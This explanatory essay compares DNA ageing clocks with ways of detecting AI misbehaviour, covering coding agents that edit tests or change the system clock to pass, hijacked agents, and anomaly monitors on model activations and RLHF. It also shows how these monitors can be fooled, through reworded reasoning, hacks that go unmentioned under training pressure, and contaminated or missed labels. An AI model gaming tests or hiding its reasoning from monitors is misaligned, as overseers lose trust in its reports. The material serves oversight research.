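The most direct remedy for contamination is to train only on trusted data, but someone has to check those data, and the check must be very thorough when misbehaviour is rare. In the example above, the test edit still looks less suspicious than the harmless command after contamination is reduced from 10% to 1%. It looks more suspicious only when contamination falls below about 0.1%. Trusted data can also become outdated as normal behaviour changes. A small trusted dataset will lack many rare but harmless acts, so a model trained on it will raise false alarms about them.

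Automatic cleaning takes less work. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder for only ten rounds. In these early rounds, reconstruction quality tends to fluctuate differently for anomalies than for normal cases, so the method removes the cases whose fluctuations stand out. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average and kept at least 90% of the normal cases. But it also removed cases from clean data and worked poorly on heavily contaminated data.

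Other methods keep all the data but limit the influence of suspicious cases. *RoCA (2025)* argues that methods that give such cases no weight in training waste information about what anomalies look like. Many methods also require the analyst to know the contamination rate in advance.

Limiting a model's capacity, for instance by keeping fewer components, prevents it from reconstructing everything. It also increases the error on unusual but normal cases, much as over-regularizing brain-age models makes them less accurate on healthy people. A limited model can still have blind spots, since the network that failed on 4s, 5s and 7s had a middle layer of only two numbers. Some designers add a memory module to the autoencoder to restrict what it can reconstruct. Bouman and Heskes say this helps but makes reconstruction much worse and training more complicated. Šmídl and colleagues say a network's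 settings are difficult to choose without known anomalies.

A third approach is to compare two models. Suppose one is trained on trusted data and the other on data with 1% contamination. The surprise of the test edit is 13.8 nats under the first model and 9.2 under the second, a difference of 4.6. The harmless oddity has a surprise of 11.5 nats under both, so its difference is zero. The subtraction removes surprise unrelated to misbehaviour, and the contamination now helps detection. However, this approach requires a second model and still depends on trusted data. If both models were trained on the same contaminated data, the difference would be zero for the test edit too.

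A related method detects AI-generated text using an implicit reward, usually defined as the log probability a language model gives a text after further training minus the log probability it gave before. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model (2026)* reports F1 scores of 90% to 91% with a family of small models, in tests on unfamiliar subjects, generators and attempts at evasion. The detector tended to work better when the texts used to set its threshold were similar in length to those it classified.

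Patra and Ben Taieb combine two models by addition instead. They add a weighted score from a second source to the score of a detector trained on contaminated data. For images, this source was CLIP, a model that can compare a picture with written descriptions of normal and defective objects. They tested the method with 10% contamination.

In most cases the combination did better than the original detector. On pictures of clothing, one detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.93, although CLIP alone reached 0.96. On pictures of industrial products, another detector had an AUC of 0.84 and CLIP 0.86, while the combination reached 0.88. But on pictures of house numbers, CLIP was weaker than a third detector, and adding it lowered that detector's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. An analyst with labelled anomalies could work out which source to weight more heavily. Patra and Ben Taieb tried to set the weight without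 labels, by trusting whichever source gave the more confident scores, but this did not always improve the results.

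## Where AI oversight relies on such deviations

An overseer of AI systems could predict a proxy target, as an ageing clock does, or model normal behaviour, as a growth chart does. The coding-agent example shows how predicting a proxy target can go wrong. Most published schemes model normal behaviour and have different weaknesses.

### The coding example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An overseer has records of 1,000 episodes in which the agent's code passed the automated tests. The agent solved the task honestly in 900 of them and cheated by editing the tests in the other 100. Two reference predictors read the transcripts and estimate the probability of a pass.

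Predictor A uses only the quality of the work. It gives honest episodes a probability of 0.8 and hacked episodes 0.2, because the hacked episodes contain poor work. Predictor B also uses edits to the test files, and gives honest episodes 0.85 and hacked episodes 0.97.

The residual is again prediction minus observation. Every episode passed, so the observed value is always 1. Predictor A's residuals are −0.2 for honest episodes and −0.8 for hacks, and Predictor B's are −0.15 and −0.03. Their mean squared errors are:

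A: (900 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.8²)/1,000 = 0.100

B: (900 × 0.15² + 100 × 0.03²)/1,000 = 0.020

Predictor B's error is about a fifth of Predictor A's. But if the overseer reviews the 100 episodes with the largest residuals, they find all 100 hacks using Predictor A and none using Predictor B, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.

Editing the tests does make them pass, so Predictor B has not overfitted, and its advantage would carry over to new episodes for as long as the agent cheats in the same way. Including failed episodes would probably widen the gap between the two predictors, because poor work usually fails without a test edit and passes with one, and Predictor A has to give both cases the same probability of passing.

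An AUC of 0 separates the groups as well as an AUC of 1, so the overseer could in theory review the smallest residuals instead, but this works only because the example is so simple. If 300 of the honest episodes contained excellent work and Predictor B gave them 0.98, the overseer would review all 300 before reaching the first hack. The overseer would also need to know about some hacks already to realise that the rule should be reversed.

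### Restricting the inputs or the training data

Restricting the predictor's inputs can prevent the loss, as can training it only on episodes that someone has checked for cheating. The table adds two predictors to the example. One is Predictor A with a leak that reveals half of the hacks, perhaps because the agent sometimes mentions in its closing message that it "updated" the tests. The other has all of Predictor B's inputs but was trained only on checked episodes. The AUC is for an overseer who reviews the largest residuals first.

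| Predictor | Honest episodes | Hacks | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (quality of work only) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| B (quality and test edits) | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 0.0 |
| A with a leak | 0.80 | 0.20 or 0.97 | 0.068 | 0.5 |
| B's inputs, trusted training | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.084 | 1.0 |

Predictor A follows the advice of Hertel and colleagues to choose inputs on theoretical grounds. An overseer can search directly for known hacks such as test edits, so the residual is most useful for hacks that nobody has thought of. A list of permitted inputs is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody would know to forbid an input that reveals an unknown hack. A predictor whose inputs reveal only half the hacks looks more accurate than Predictor A, but its AUC is no better than guessing.

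Restricting the inputs only preserves a signal that already exists. Predictor A works because the hacked runs contain poor work. If a more capable agent wrote good code and then edited the one test that still failed, Predictor A would give that run 0.8, the same as a run with no tampering.

With trusted training, the predictor can read everything because its training data contains no episodes in which an edit caused the pass. It is as accurate as Predictor B on honest episodes. Across all 1,000 episodes, its error is about four times Predictor B's, and almost all of the difference comes from the hacks. An analyst who compared only overall error would therefore wrongly choose Predictor B.

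However, the 0.20 that this predictor assigns to hacks is an assumption. If the trusted episodes contain no test edits, training doesn't determine how the predictor responds to one. If they contain legitimate edits, such as when a task asks for new tests, the predictor may learn to associate test edits with passing. Any hacks that the check misses would also contaminate the training data and teach the predictor to expect hacks.

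*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports a case of inputs missing from a detector's training data. The paper studied detectors for agents that attackers had hijacked by planting instructions in the output of the agents' tools. One detector, a neural network that read the sequence of tools an agent used, represented every unfamiliar tool by the same special symbol. That symbol never appeared in the training data, so the network's response to it was arbitrary. When fewer than about half of an agent's tool calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tools in the training data with the symbol removed the reversal for this network. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, not from prediction errors, but a predictor trained only on trusted episodes would have the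 same gap.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a detector that resembles Predictor A. It calculates the ratio of proxy reward to true reward in normal episodes, stores the median, and treats episodes whose ratio is far from that median as suspect. A better fit makes the median more precise, which does no harm because the detector has no input from which it could learn to expect a hack. Contamination also does little harm. If 10% of the supposedly normal episodes were hacks with inflated ratios, the median would move only to the 56th percentile of the honest ratios. However, the detector requires measuring the true reward, and an overseer who could do that for every episode would have little need for a detector.

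### Unusual activity inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for misbehaviour in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022. An analyst records the activations on trusted examples, describes their distribution and flags later examples that fall far outside it. The analyst hopes to notice when a model gives an acceptable-looking answer for an unusual reason, without having to know the reason. The method has no proxy target, and a better fit means a more accurate description of the trusted activations.

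Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had trained to behave in two ways. A typical question asks whether a character thinks a city has more than a given number of inhabitants. The model should answer correctly if the character has one of 16 "Alice-like" names, but use a faulty rule of thumb if the character has one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about geography, science, sentiment, logical inference and arithmetic.

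The detectors' trusted data consisted of easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test data consisted of hard questions with 12 other names of each type. A detector therefore had to recognise honest answers to harder questions with unfamiliar names as normal, and still flag the answers to questions with Bob-like names.

The simplest detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example lies from the average of the trusted examples and gives more weight to departures in directions where those examples vary little. Another, the local outlier factor, checks whether an example lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. The most elaborate detector used a normalizing flow, a flexible neural network that assigns a probability density to each example. The researchers called these detectors online because they could score each new example as it arrived. Quantum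 entropy, an offline detector, also used the whole unlabelled test set to find directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data.

The table shows the average AUC for telling Bob-like from Alice-like examples. The researchers report results for the flow only on Llama.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy (offline) | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
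| Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Density from the flow | – | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output | – | 0.74 |

These averages combine very different results across subjects. On Llama, the average AUC ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 across the five arithmetic tasks, but from 0.42 to 0.53 across the other five. Llama never properly learned the two behaviours on three of the non-arithmetic tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn them for city populations and sentiment, but the best AUCs there were still only 0.58 and 0.74. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

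With quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUC was still 0.93 on questions where both characters would give the same answer, compared with 0.96 where their answers would differ. An overseer who saw only the answers could not have told the characters apart when the answers matched.

### Whether a better description of normal activations would help

The experiments did not vary the accuracy of the reference while keeping everything else the same. The flow comes closest, but its results are weak evidence about whether a more flexible description of the trusted data makes detection worse. On addition problems its density did no better than guessing, but the Mahalanobis distance calculated from the same flow's output had an AUC of 0.99, so the flow had preserved the information and the density score failed to use it. The flow had also learned from the original language model, before the quirky training,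 so its density measured what was unusual for that model rather than for the trusted examples.

The exact form of the description seems to matter less than the activations themselves. The scores of the Mahalanobis and local outlier detectors correlated at 0.97 across subjects and layers. Johnston and colleagues also measured the separation between the Alice-like and Bob-like activations, and found that no detector did well where it was very small and few did badly where it was large.

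A more serious threat is that harmless differences can hide the signal. In an earlier research update, EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose worked, plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions. In one middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated the Alice-like examples from the Bob-like ones. The next direction partly separated the easy trusted questions from hard questions that the model answered honestly. The Mahalanobis distance combines both differences into one number, so a more precise description of the easy questions would also make honest answers to hard questions look more unusual. More varied trusted data would help more than a closer fit to the same data.

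The science questions were accidentally an extreme case, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data. The average AUC was 0.52 on Mistral and 0.42 on Llama, so on Llama the honest examples tended to look more unusual than the Bob-like ones.

The offline detector can avoid part of this problem because it gives extra weight to the direction in which the test data vary most. If that direction mostly reflects the difference between the two characters, the detector finds it. But Bob-like examples were common in the test data. If misbehaviour were rare, the largest variation would more likely come from something harmless, such as how difficult the questions are.

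Some of the early success also came from a shortcut. The first version of the task, which EleutherAI published in December 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. The average AUC was 0.95. After the researchers varied the names, the best online detector in EleutherAI's update reached 0.87 and the best offline one 0.94. Johnston and colleagues found that varying the names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except one kind of arithmetic.

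How well a detector works depends on the monitored model as well as the reference. EleutherAI also tried the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images, which are subtly altered to fool an image classifier. The detector's AUC was about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but no better than chance for one trained to resist such images. Llama, the more capable of the two language models, was also harder to monitor than Mistral. Johnston and colleagues say two models are too few to establish a trend, and cite earlier work in which larger models made anomalies easier to detect.

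### Prediction error in agents' plans

Several recent detectors use reconstruction error to check the sequences of steps that AI agents take. For *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained an autoencoder with a middle layer of 128 numbers on 5,752 valid sequences. A large reconstruction error suggests an incoherent plan. Advani also trained the network to match sequences to their tasks, so that it can detect a coherent plan for the wrong task.

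Advani tested the two parts separately and together on a set with equal numbers of valid and faulty sequences. Reconstruction error alone had an F1 score of 0.75, matching alone 0.82 and the combination 0.92. A detector that flagged every sequence would score 0.67, so reconstruction error alone was only slightly better.

A better fit would probably help this detector. Its F1 score fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. Advani attributes this to the fixed 128 numbers, which cannot hold a long sequence, so long but valid plans have large reconstruction errors. A more capable network would remove these errors, much as a better laboratory technique removes the noise from the blood marker X1. But it might also reconstruct faulty plans more accurately.

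Sequence length may also have made the task easier. For most of the tests, Advani created faulty plans by having a language model insert one to three invalid steps into valid ones. This made the faulty plans longer, and reconstruction error rises with length. Advani acknowledges that using a language model to create the faults risks circularity, and adds two outside collections of real failures, in which the detector caught 86% and 92% of cases. Those collections contained no valid sequences, though, so they cannot be used to measure the detector's false alarm rate.

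*LumiMAS* (2025) describes a similar approach for groups of cooperating agents. Its detector learns from event sequences in benign logs, with a threshold chosen to maximise the F1 score on separate validation data. Only 100 of the 800 test logs were benign, so flagging every log would give an F1 score of 0.93. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a model on labelled examples of normal and deliberately spoiled sequences instead of using prediction error.

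Misbehaviour is likely to be much rarer in practice than in these tests. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for agents, including Advani's, and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. They calculated that if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of the alerts from a detector with an AUC of 0.88 would be correct, which is about 12 false alerts for every true one.

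In the same study, detectors trained on one collection of agent sessions ranked sessions from another no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. This included a type of detector that reached 0.996 when trained and tested within the second collection. These detectors had labelled attacks to learn from. A model of normal behaviour could fail for similar reasons if it learned patterns specific to one set of agents and tools.

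### Comparison with a trusted policy

Another approach uses a second AI system as the reference. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) introduced a benchmark called Polynomaly, which gave a detector a trusted policy that humans had verified as having an acceptable but not maximal true reward. The detector then had to decide whether other policies, trained on a flawed reward, were acceptable or problematic.

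The benchmark was meant for situations such as traffic control or the response to COVID, where overseers rarely or never see the true reward. The researchers estimated each policy's true reward from 5 to 32 trial runs, and one of them then assigned the policy's correct label by comparing it with the other policies. The detectors therefore classified whole policies, whereas the coding example involves classifying single episodes.

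Pan and colleagues chose small and medium-sized networks as the trusted policies because their earlier experiments had shown that smaller models earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking. But a small network is less skilled, so a more capable policy will differ from it even when behaving honestly. A better-fitting reference here is one whose actions are closer to those of a capable and honest policy.

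Suppose a detector counts how often a policy and the reference model choose different actions in the same situation. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reference policy | Disagreement with a capable honest policy | Disagreement with a hacking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Small and honest | 30% | 40% |
| Stronger and honest | 5% | 35% |
| Stronger, with the same hack | 35% | 5% |

A stronger honest reference removes most of the disagreement caused by differences in skill, so the hack is easier to see. But the usual way to get a stronger policy is to train a larger network for longer, and if the reward has the same flaw, the reference may learn the same hack. Comparing policies with that reference would then make the honest one look suspicious and the hacking one look normal, as with Predictor B.

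Pan and colleagues report that reward hacking often involves an abrupt change in behaviour. This finding made small networks attractive as references, but it also makes improving them risky. A series of stronger references could sharpen the signal at every step until one crosses the threshold for that change and reverses the signal. An overseer would therefore have to verify each new reference separately, which requires the true reward that the detector was supposed to do without.

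### Distance from an earlier version of the model

Developers of language models use a similar comparison during reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the language model then trains to score well with it. The reference is the language model as it was just before this stage, after supervised fine-tuning had trained it to imitate human-written answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the default check is to track the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model and the reference. This is the log probability that the current model gives an answer minus the log probability that the reference gives it, averaged over the current model's answers.

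The same survey notes that severe over-optimisation of the reward routinely occurs even under strict limits on this divergence. An example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Suppose the reference uses a certain hack in one answer in 10,000 and training raises this to one in 100. That change adds about 0.04 nats to the divergence. If training also teaches the model to open half of its answers with a harmless greeting that the reference used in one answer in 100, the greeting adds about 1.6 nats, over 40 times as much as the hack.

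A reference with the right greeting habits would fit better and remove that distraction. The developer could get one by using a later version of the model, but that version has also had more training on the flawed reward. Like a stronger trusted policy, it may already have learned the hack.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) kept the same reference model but changed what they measured. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a set of numbers that retains what helps to predict human preferences and discards as much else as possible. They calculated the Mahalanobis distance between each new answer and the reference model's answers in this compressed form. They flagged an answer if, assuming the reference model's answers follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of them would lie as far from the average.

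Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers, while ordinary answers from the trained models stayed close to the reference. This pattern did not appear in a standard reward model. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing irrelevant variation from the measurements, which the two-input model also predicts would help. The evidence is limited to hacks that GPT-4 could recognise from a list of common patterns, such as excessive caution.

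This design offers some protection against missing a hack completely, because the reward depends only on the compressed numbers and an answer can't earn a higher reward without changing them. But a hack could still produce numbers typical of a good honest answer. Its distance would then be small, and a more accurate description of the reference answers would not help detect it.

Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a penalty during training, to teach the language model to avoid outlying answers. They report that this improves the answers, as judged by GPT-4. The penalty also makes the distance harder to interpret as a warning sign, because a small distance might mean that the model has stopped hacking or that it has learned hacks that don't produce outliers.

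In that case training changes the monitored model while the reference stays the same. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example of such pressure from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small experimental run that put training pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

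## Training on the outcome instead

Many of the problems described so far arise because a model learns to predict something its users don't really care about. The builders of DNA clocks responded by retargeting, or training a model on an outcome closer to the hidden property. But a retargeted clock still needs a stand-in for biological age, and PhenoAge, GrimAge and DunedinPACE each use a different one.

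### PhenoAge: a mortality score from blood tests

Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, suspected that training on chronological age leaves out useful methylation sites. Some sites might hardly change with time but still differ between healthy and unhealthy people of the same age. They built PhenoAge in two steps:

1. They fitted a survival model to 9,926 American adults with more than 23 years of mortality records, using chronological age and 42 clinical measures. A penalty reduced the 42 measures to nine, including blood glucose, white-cell count and markers of inflammation and kidney function. They converted the predicted risk into years and called the result phenotypic age.
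2. They calculated phenotypic age for 456 people in an Italian study and used elastic net to predict it from methylation. The model kept 513 of the 20,169 sites they considered.

The second step uses no data on deaths. The mortality information comes from a large study without methylation data, and it can be applied to the smaller study because both recorded the same nine clinical measures. In five other samples, each extra year of PhenoAge was associated with a 4.5% higher death rate among people of the same chronological age.

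The new proxy is phenotypic age. If a condition shortens life without affecting any of the nine measures, the second step isn't trained to detect it. Harmless variation in those measures can also count as ageing. For example, creatinine, one of the nine, varies with muscle mass.

The new target, phenotypic age, also still correlates strongly with chronological age (0.94 in a validation sample of 6,209 Americans), so proxy-only features remain useful for predicting it. Suppose we train the predictor in the two-input model on C + D instead of C, and that the new target measures D exactly. The best weight on X1, the input that contains D, rises from 0.36 to 0.59. The age-adjusted prediction's correlation with D rises from 0.36 to 0.53, which is still below the 0.60 that X1 gives alone.

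Including chronological age as an input recovers the rest of the correlation, and so does training on people who are all the same age. In both cases X2 has nothing left to contribute, so its weight falls to zero and the correlation returns to 0.60. The methylation step of PhenoAge does neither, but GrimAge includes chronological age as an input, and DunedinPACE was trained on people born within a year of each other.

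### GrimAge: time to death, with smoking as an input

Lu, Quach and colleagues (2019), in *DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, trained on deaths directly, but not straight from the methylation sites:

1. They used 1,731 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study, to build methylation-based estimates of 88 blood proteins. They built another for pack-years of smoking (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking).
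2. They checked the protein estimates in 625 other participants and kept the 12 that correlated more than 0.35 with the measured levels.
3. They fitted a survival model for time to death, using the 12 protein estimates, the smoking estimate, age and sex. The model retained seven of the proteins and all three of the other inputs.
4. They rescaled the predicted risk into years and used the residual after regression on chronological age.

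Across 6,935 people outside the training data, each extra year of this residual was associated with a 10% higher death rate.

The new proxy is death from any cause, but people also die early for reasons other than fast ageing. Smoking is the clearest case, partly because methylation tracks it closely. The smoking estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with reported pack-years in the Framingham test sample, a closer match than for any of the protein estimates.

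Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Relative contributions of six lifestyle- and health-related exposures to epigenetic aging*, compared smoking with alcohol, diet, education, sleep and physical activity in 744 middle-aged Americans. Among the exposures associated with a higher GrimAge residual, smoking accounted for 83.5% of the combined association, though this is not a share of all the variation in GrimAge. Among the 459 people who had never smoked, the other five exposures together had no clear association with the residual.

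GrimAge's association with smoking is partly built in, because the clock contains a smoking estimate. *Epigenome-wide association study and epigenetic age acceleration associated with cigarette smoking* found that Costa Ricans who had ever smoked were 3.07 years older on GrimAge than those who had not, and describes the result as expected for this reason. Removing the estimate would not remove the association, though. PhenoAge has no smoking term, yet Kim and colleagues found that smoking dominated its positive associations just as heavily, at 86%.

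Smoking doesn't account for all of GrimAge's predictive power either, since Lu and colleagues found the same 10% rise in the death rate per year of GrimAge residual among 3,988 people who had never smoked. Oddly, the smoking estimate alone predicted deaths among people who said they had never smoked. The estimate also predicted deaths better than reported pack-years did, perhaps because people misreport their smoking or because methylation reflects how much damage smoking did to each person.

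Lu and colleagues trained a model to predict time to death directly from methylation sites, without intermediate steps. It predicted mortality less well than GrimAge and appeared to depend more on smoking. Deaths are rare compared with the number of candidate sites, so a penalised model may just pick up the strongest cause of death that shows in the blood. GrimAge's protein estimates gave it signals other than smoking. *DNA methylation GrimAge version 2* (Lu, Binder and colleagues, 2022) added estimates of C-reactive protein and haemoglobin A1C, which are markers of inflammation and blood sugar, and kept the smoking term.

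Whether the smoking signal is a flaw depends on what the clock is for. A life insurer would want it, but it could mislead in a trial of an anti-ageing drug. If more people in the treated group happened to give up smoking, the effect of quitting might be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

### DunedinPACE: measured decline at one age

Belsky, Caspi and colleagues (2022), in *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging*, used a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Their target is a rate of change:

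1. They tracked 19 measures of the heart, lungs, kidneys, liver, immune system, metabolism and teeth at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45.
2. They estimated how fast each measure was changing in each person, then added the 19 rates together.
3. They scaled the total so that the average person aged one biological year per calendar year. The slowest aged 0.40 years per year and the fastest 2.44.
4. They used elastic net to predict this pace from methylation in blood taken at age 45. The model kept 173 sites.

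Everyone in the training data was the same age, so the model could not improve by learning to predict chronological age. This also avoids a problem with clocks trained on people of mixed ages, which can treat the effects of generational differences in diet and pollution as signs of ageing. Because the target is a change, someone who has had poor lung function since childhood counts as ageing fast only if it is getting worse.

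Belsky and colleagues also reduced noise by restricting the model to sites that give similar readings when a laboratory repeats the test. Repeat results for the same blood sample had a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for an earlier version of the clock. In the two-input model, this is like reducing the noise in X1.

The new proxy is the summed decline of 19 chosen measures between the ages of 26 and 45. The sum gives a standard amount of decline in the gums about the same weight as the same amount in the kidneys, and it relies on decline in early middle age resembling decline at 80. *Mortality Associations With DNA Methylation-Based Biological Aging and Physical Functioning Measures* found that DunedinPACE was less strongly linked to mortality than GrimAge, and suggests that DunedinPACE may be less useful in older people. Most of the Dunedin participants were white,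 and all came from one city.

In a British sample, reported smoking history still explained 13% of the variation in DunedinPACE, compared with 30% for the earlier version. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* describes that earlier version, which used 18 measures over 12 years. *Lifestyle factors and DNA methylation-based aging clocks* found that, among older adults in Singapore, smoking history was the lifestyle factor most consistently correlated with both GrimAge and DunedinPACE. Changes in the mixture of blood cells do not seem to fully explain the link, because *Impact of tobacco smoking on estimated telomere shortening and epigenetic age acceleration* found higher DunedinPACE values among smokers in every type of blood cell it examined.

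### Confirmed reward hacks as the target

In the coding-agent example, retargeting means training the model to predict which runs were confirmed hacks instead of which runs passed the tests. A retargeted model with the same inputs as Predictor B would learn that test edits are associated with cheating. Its prediction would be the warning sign, so detection would not depend on a residual.

In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained such a model on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of transcripts of AI agents working on command-line tasks. Each transcript has three labels: whether the agent received the reward, whether it did so through an exploit, and whether it was instructed to hack. After cleaning, the data contained 2,386 hacks and 4,728 other transcripts.

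Their encoder is a small neural network that turns a transcript into 128 numbers. They trained it to place transcripts with similar labels close together, then fitted a logistic regression that estimates the probability of a hack from those numbers. The encoder has about 14 million parameters, and training took 15 hours on a laptop.

The AUC was 0.947 on 690 transcripts of tasks absent from the training data. Much of that performance depended on the agents' written reasoning, as the table shows.

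| Input | AUC | Hacks caught when 5% of other runs are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.947 | 83% |
| Reasoning removed, same encoder | 0.621 | 9% |
| Reasoning removed, encoder retrained | 0.763 | 23% |

The retrained encoder's results show that commands and their outputs contain some evidence of hacking. They probably contain much more than the encoder detected, because large language models judging transcripts without the reasoning had an AUC of 0.917, though on a somewhat different set of transcripts. With the reasoning included, GPT-5.4 scored 0.951 on a subset of 442 test transcripts and the encoder scored 0.965. The researchers estimate that the encoder costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per transcript.

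Relying on reasoning is a weakness if agents stop writing down what they are doing. Belenky and colleagues had a language model reword the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged. The encoder then missed seven of them.

These labels also introduce new proxies. Every hack in the collection came from an agent that had been told to hack. Terminal-Wrench removed the instruction and used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages to hide it, but Belenky and colleagues still found references to it in 1,246 of 3,632 hacked transcripts and discarded those. On the unedited transcripts, a simple classifier that used only the words in the first two actions had an AUC of about 0.97. A detector that learned to spot the instruction would be useless on agents that hack without being told to. This makes the instruction a worse proxy than smoking,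 which also causes deaths outside the training data.

The creators rewrote the hacked transcripts but apparently not the others, so an encoder could do well partly by recognising the rewriter's style. Removing the messages would remove both that clue and any genuine evidence in them, so the results in the table can't separate their effects.

The label also covers only exploits that earned a reward, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed would count as a non-hack. GPT-5.4 gave a median suspicion score of 0.94 out of 1 to agents that were instructed to hack but did not earn a reward by hacking, compared with 0.05 for agents that never had such instructions. Belenky and colleagues attribute the high scores to the agents' discussion of their instructions, but some of those agents may have attempted a hack.

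Some tasks may be easier to hack than others, so a detector could score well by recognising the task. Comparing runs of the same task controls for this, just as comparing people of the same age controls for age in an ageing clock. For the encoder trained without reasoning, the AUC in this check was 0.72 both within tasks and across them, so this possible confound seems to be under control.

### Users' reactions as evidence of harm

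Labels can come from users' reactions as well as from reviewers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used the reactions of people talking to ChatGPT. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. The judges explained each problem they found and quoted the evidence, and a further step grouped similar problems.

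Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. Because the request was ambiguous, the mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

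A user's reaction is closer to actual harm than a test score is, but it is also a proxy. People get upset for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and they may be delighted by flattery or by a false answer they never check. A doubled violation rate is also a weak signal. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, then 4% of the flagged ones would, and the other 96% would be false alarms. The judges therefore have to separate the real violations from the many false alarms. Sheahan reports that more capable judges found more of the real problems with fewer false alarms, measured against labels from human experts.

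The reaction also shows the judges where to look without limiting what they can find. In one conversation, a user wanted help rewriting increasingly desperate requests for money. The method flagged the distress in those messages, and the judge recognised a possible romance scam. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch because the distress may have been part of the scam.

OpenAI used mood only to choose conversations to inspect, not as a training target. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to prevent users' moods from worsening, the model could learn to keep people happy while misleading them, and mood would no longer be a useful signal.

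### Scarce labels and unknown misbehaviour

The most practical objection to retargeting is that good labels are scarce. Everyone has a date of birth, so Bernabeu and colleagues could train their age predictor on 24,674 people. They had only 1,214 deaths among 18,365 people for their mortality predictor. Confirmed cases of AI misbehaviour are harder to collect than death records because someone has to investigate each one.

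GrimAge offers a partial solution. Its builders used plentiful protein measurements to reduce hundreds of thousands of methylation sites to a handful of inputs, so they needed the data on deaths only to weight those inputs. An overseer could similarly use large amounts of unlabelled or easily labelled data to summarise transcripts, then use the confirmed cases to weight the summaries. However, the overseer would lose any information the summaries leave out.

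The harder part of the objection is that labels cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already recognised, while a residual can in principle flag a hack nobody has thought of. The labelled-attack detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested did not transfer between collections of agent sessions, which is evidence that this limit matters. Belenky and colleagues used transcripts from only three agent models and did not test the encoder on any others.

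The researchers tried to use the encoder to find new types of hack. They grouped similar transcripts automatically, asked a language model to name each group, and retrained the encoder with the names as extra labels. After three rounds they had four names, and the groups were almost unrelated to whether a transcript was a hack. They concluded that the names mostly reflected the wording of the naming prompt.

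But residuals do not reliably catch unknown misbehaviour either. Predictor A would miss a hack in otherwise excellent work, and none of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested worked on every subject. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a detector that does not depend on labels, while still using the labels one has.

### Misbehaviour that labellers miss

If an agent hacks 100 runs and reviewers confirm only 60, the other 40 go into the training data labelled as honest. How much this matters depends on why the reviewers missed them.

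If they overlooked the 40 at random, the damage is small. Suppose all 100 hacks involve an edit to the test files, as do 10 honest runs. Of the 110 runs with an edit, 60 are labelled "hack", so the model learns to give such runs about a 55% probability of being a hack. That is too low, but the missed hacks still score as high as the confirmed ones and higher than runs with no edit.

But suppose the 40 missed hacks used a different method that the reviewers never thought to check for, such as changing the computer's clock to make a program seem faster. The reviewers would then label every run with a changed clock "honest", and the model would learn that changing the clock is safe. More data from the same reviewers would only make it more confident of this.

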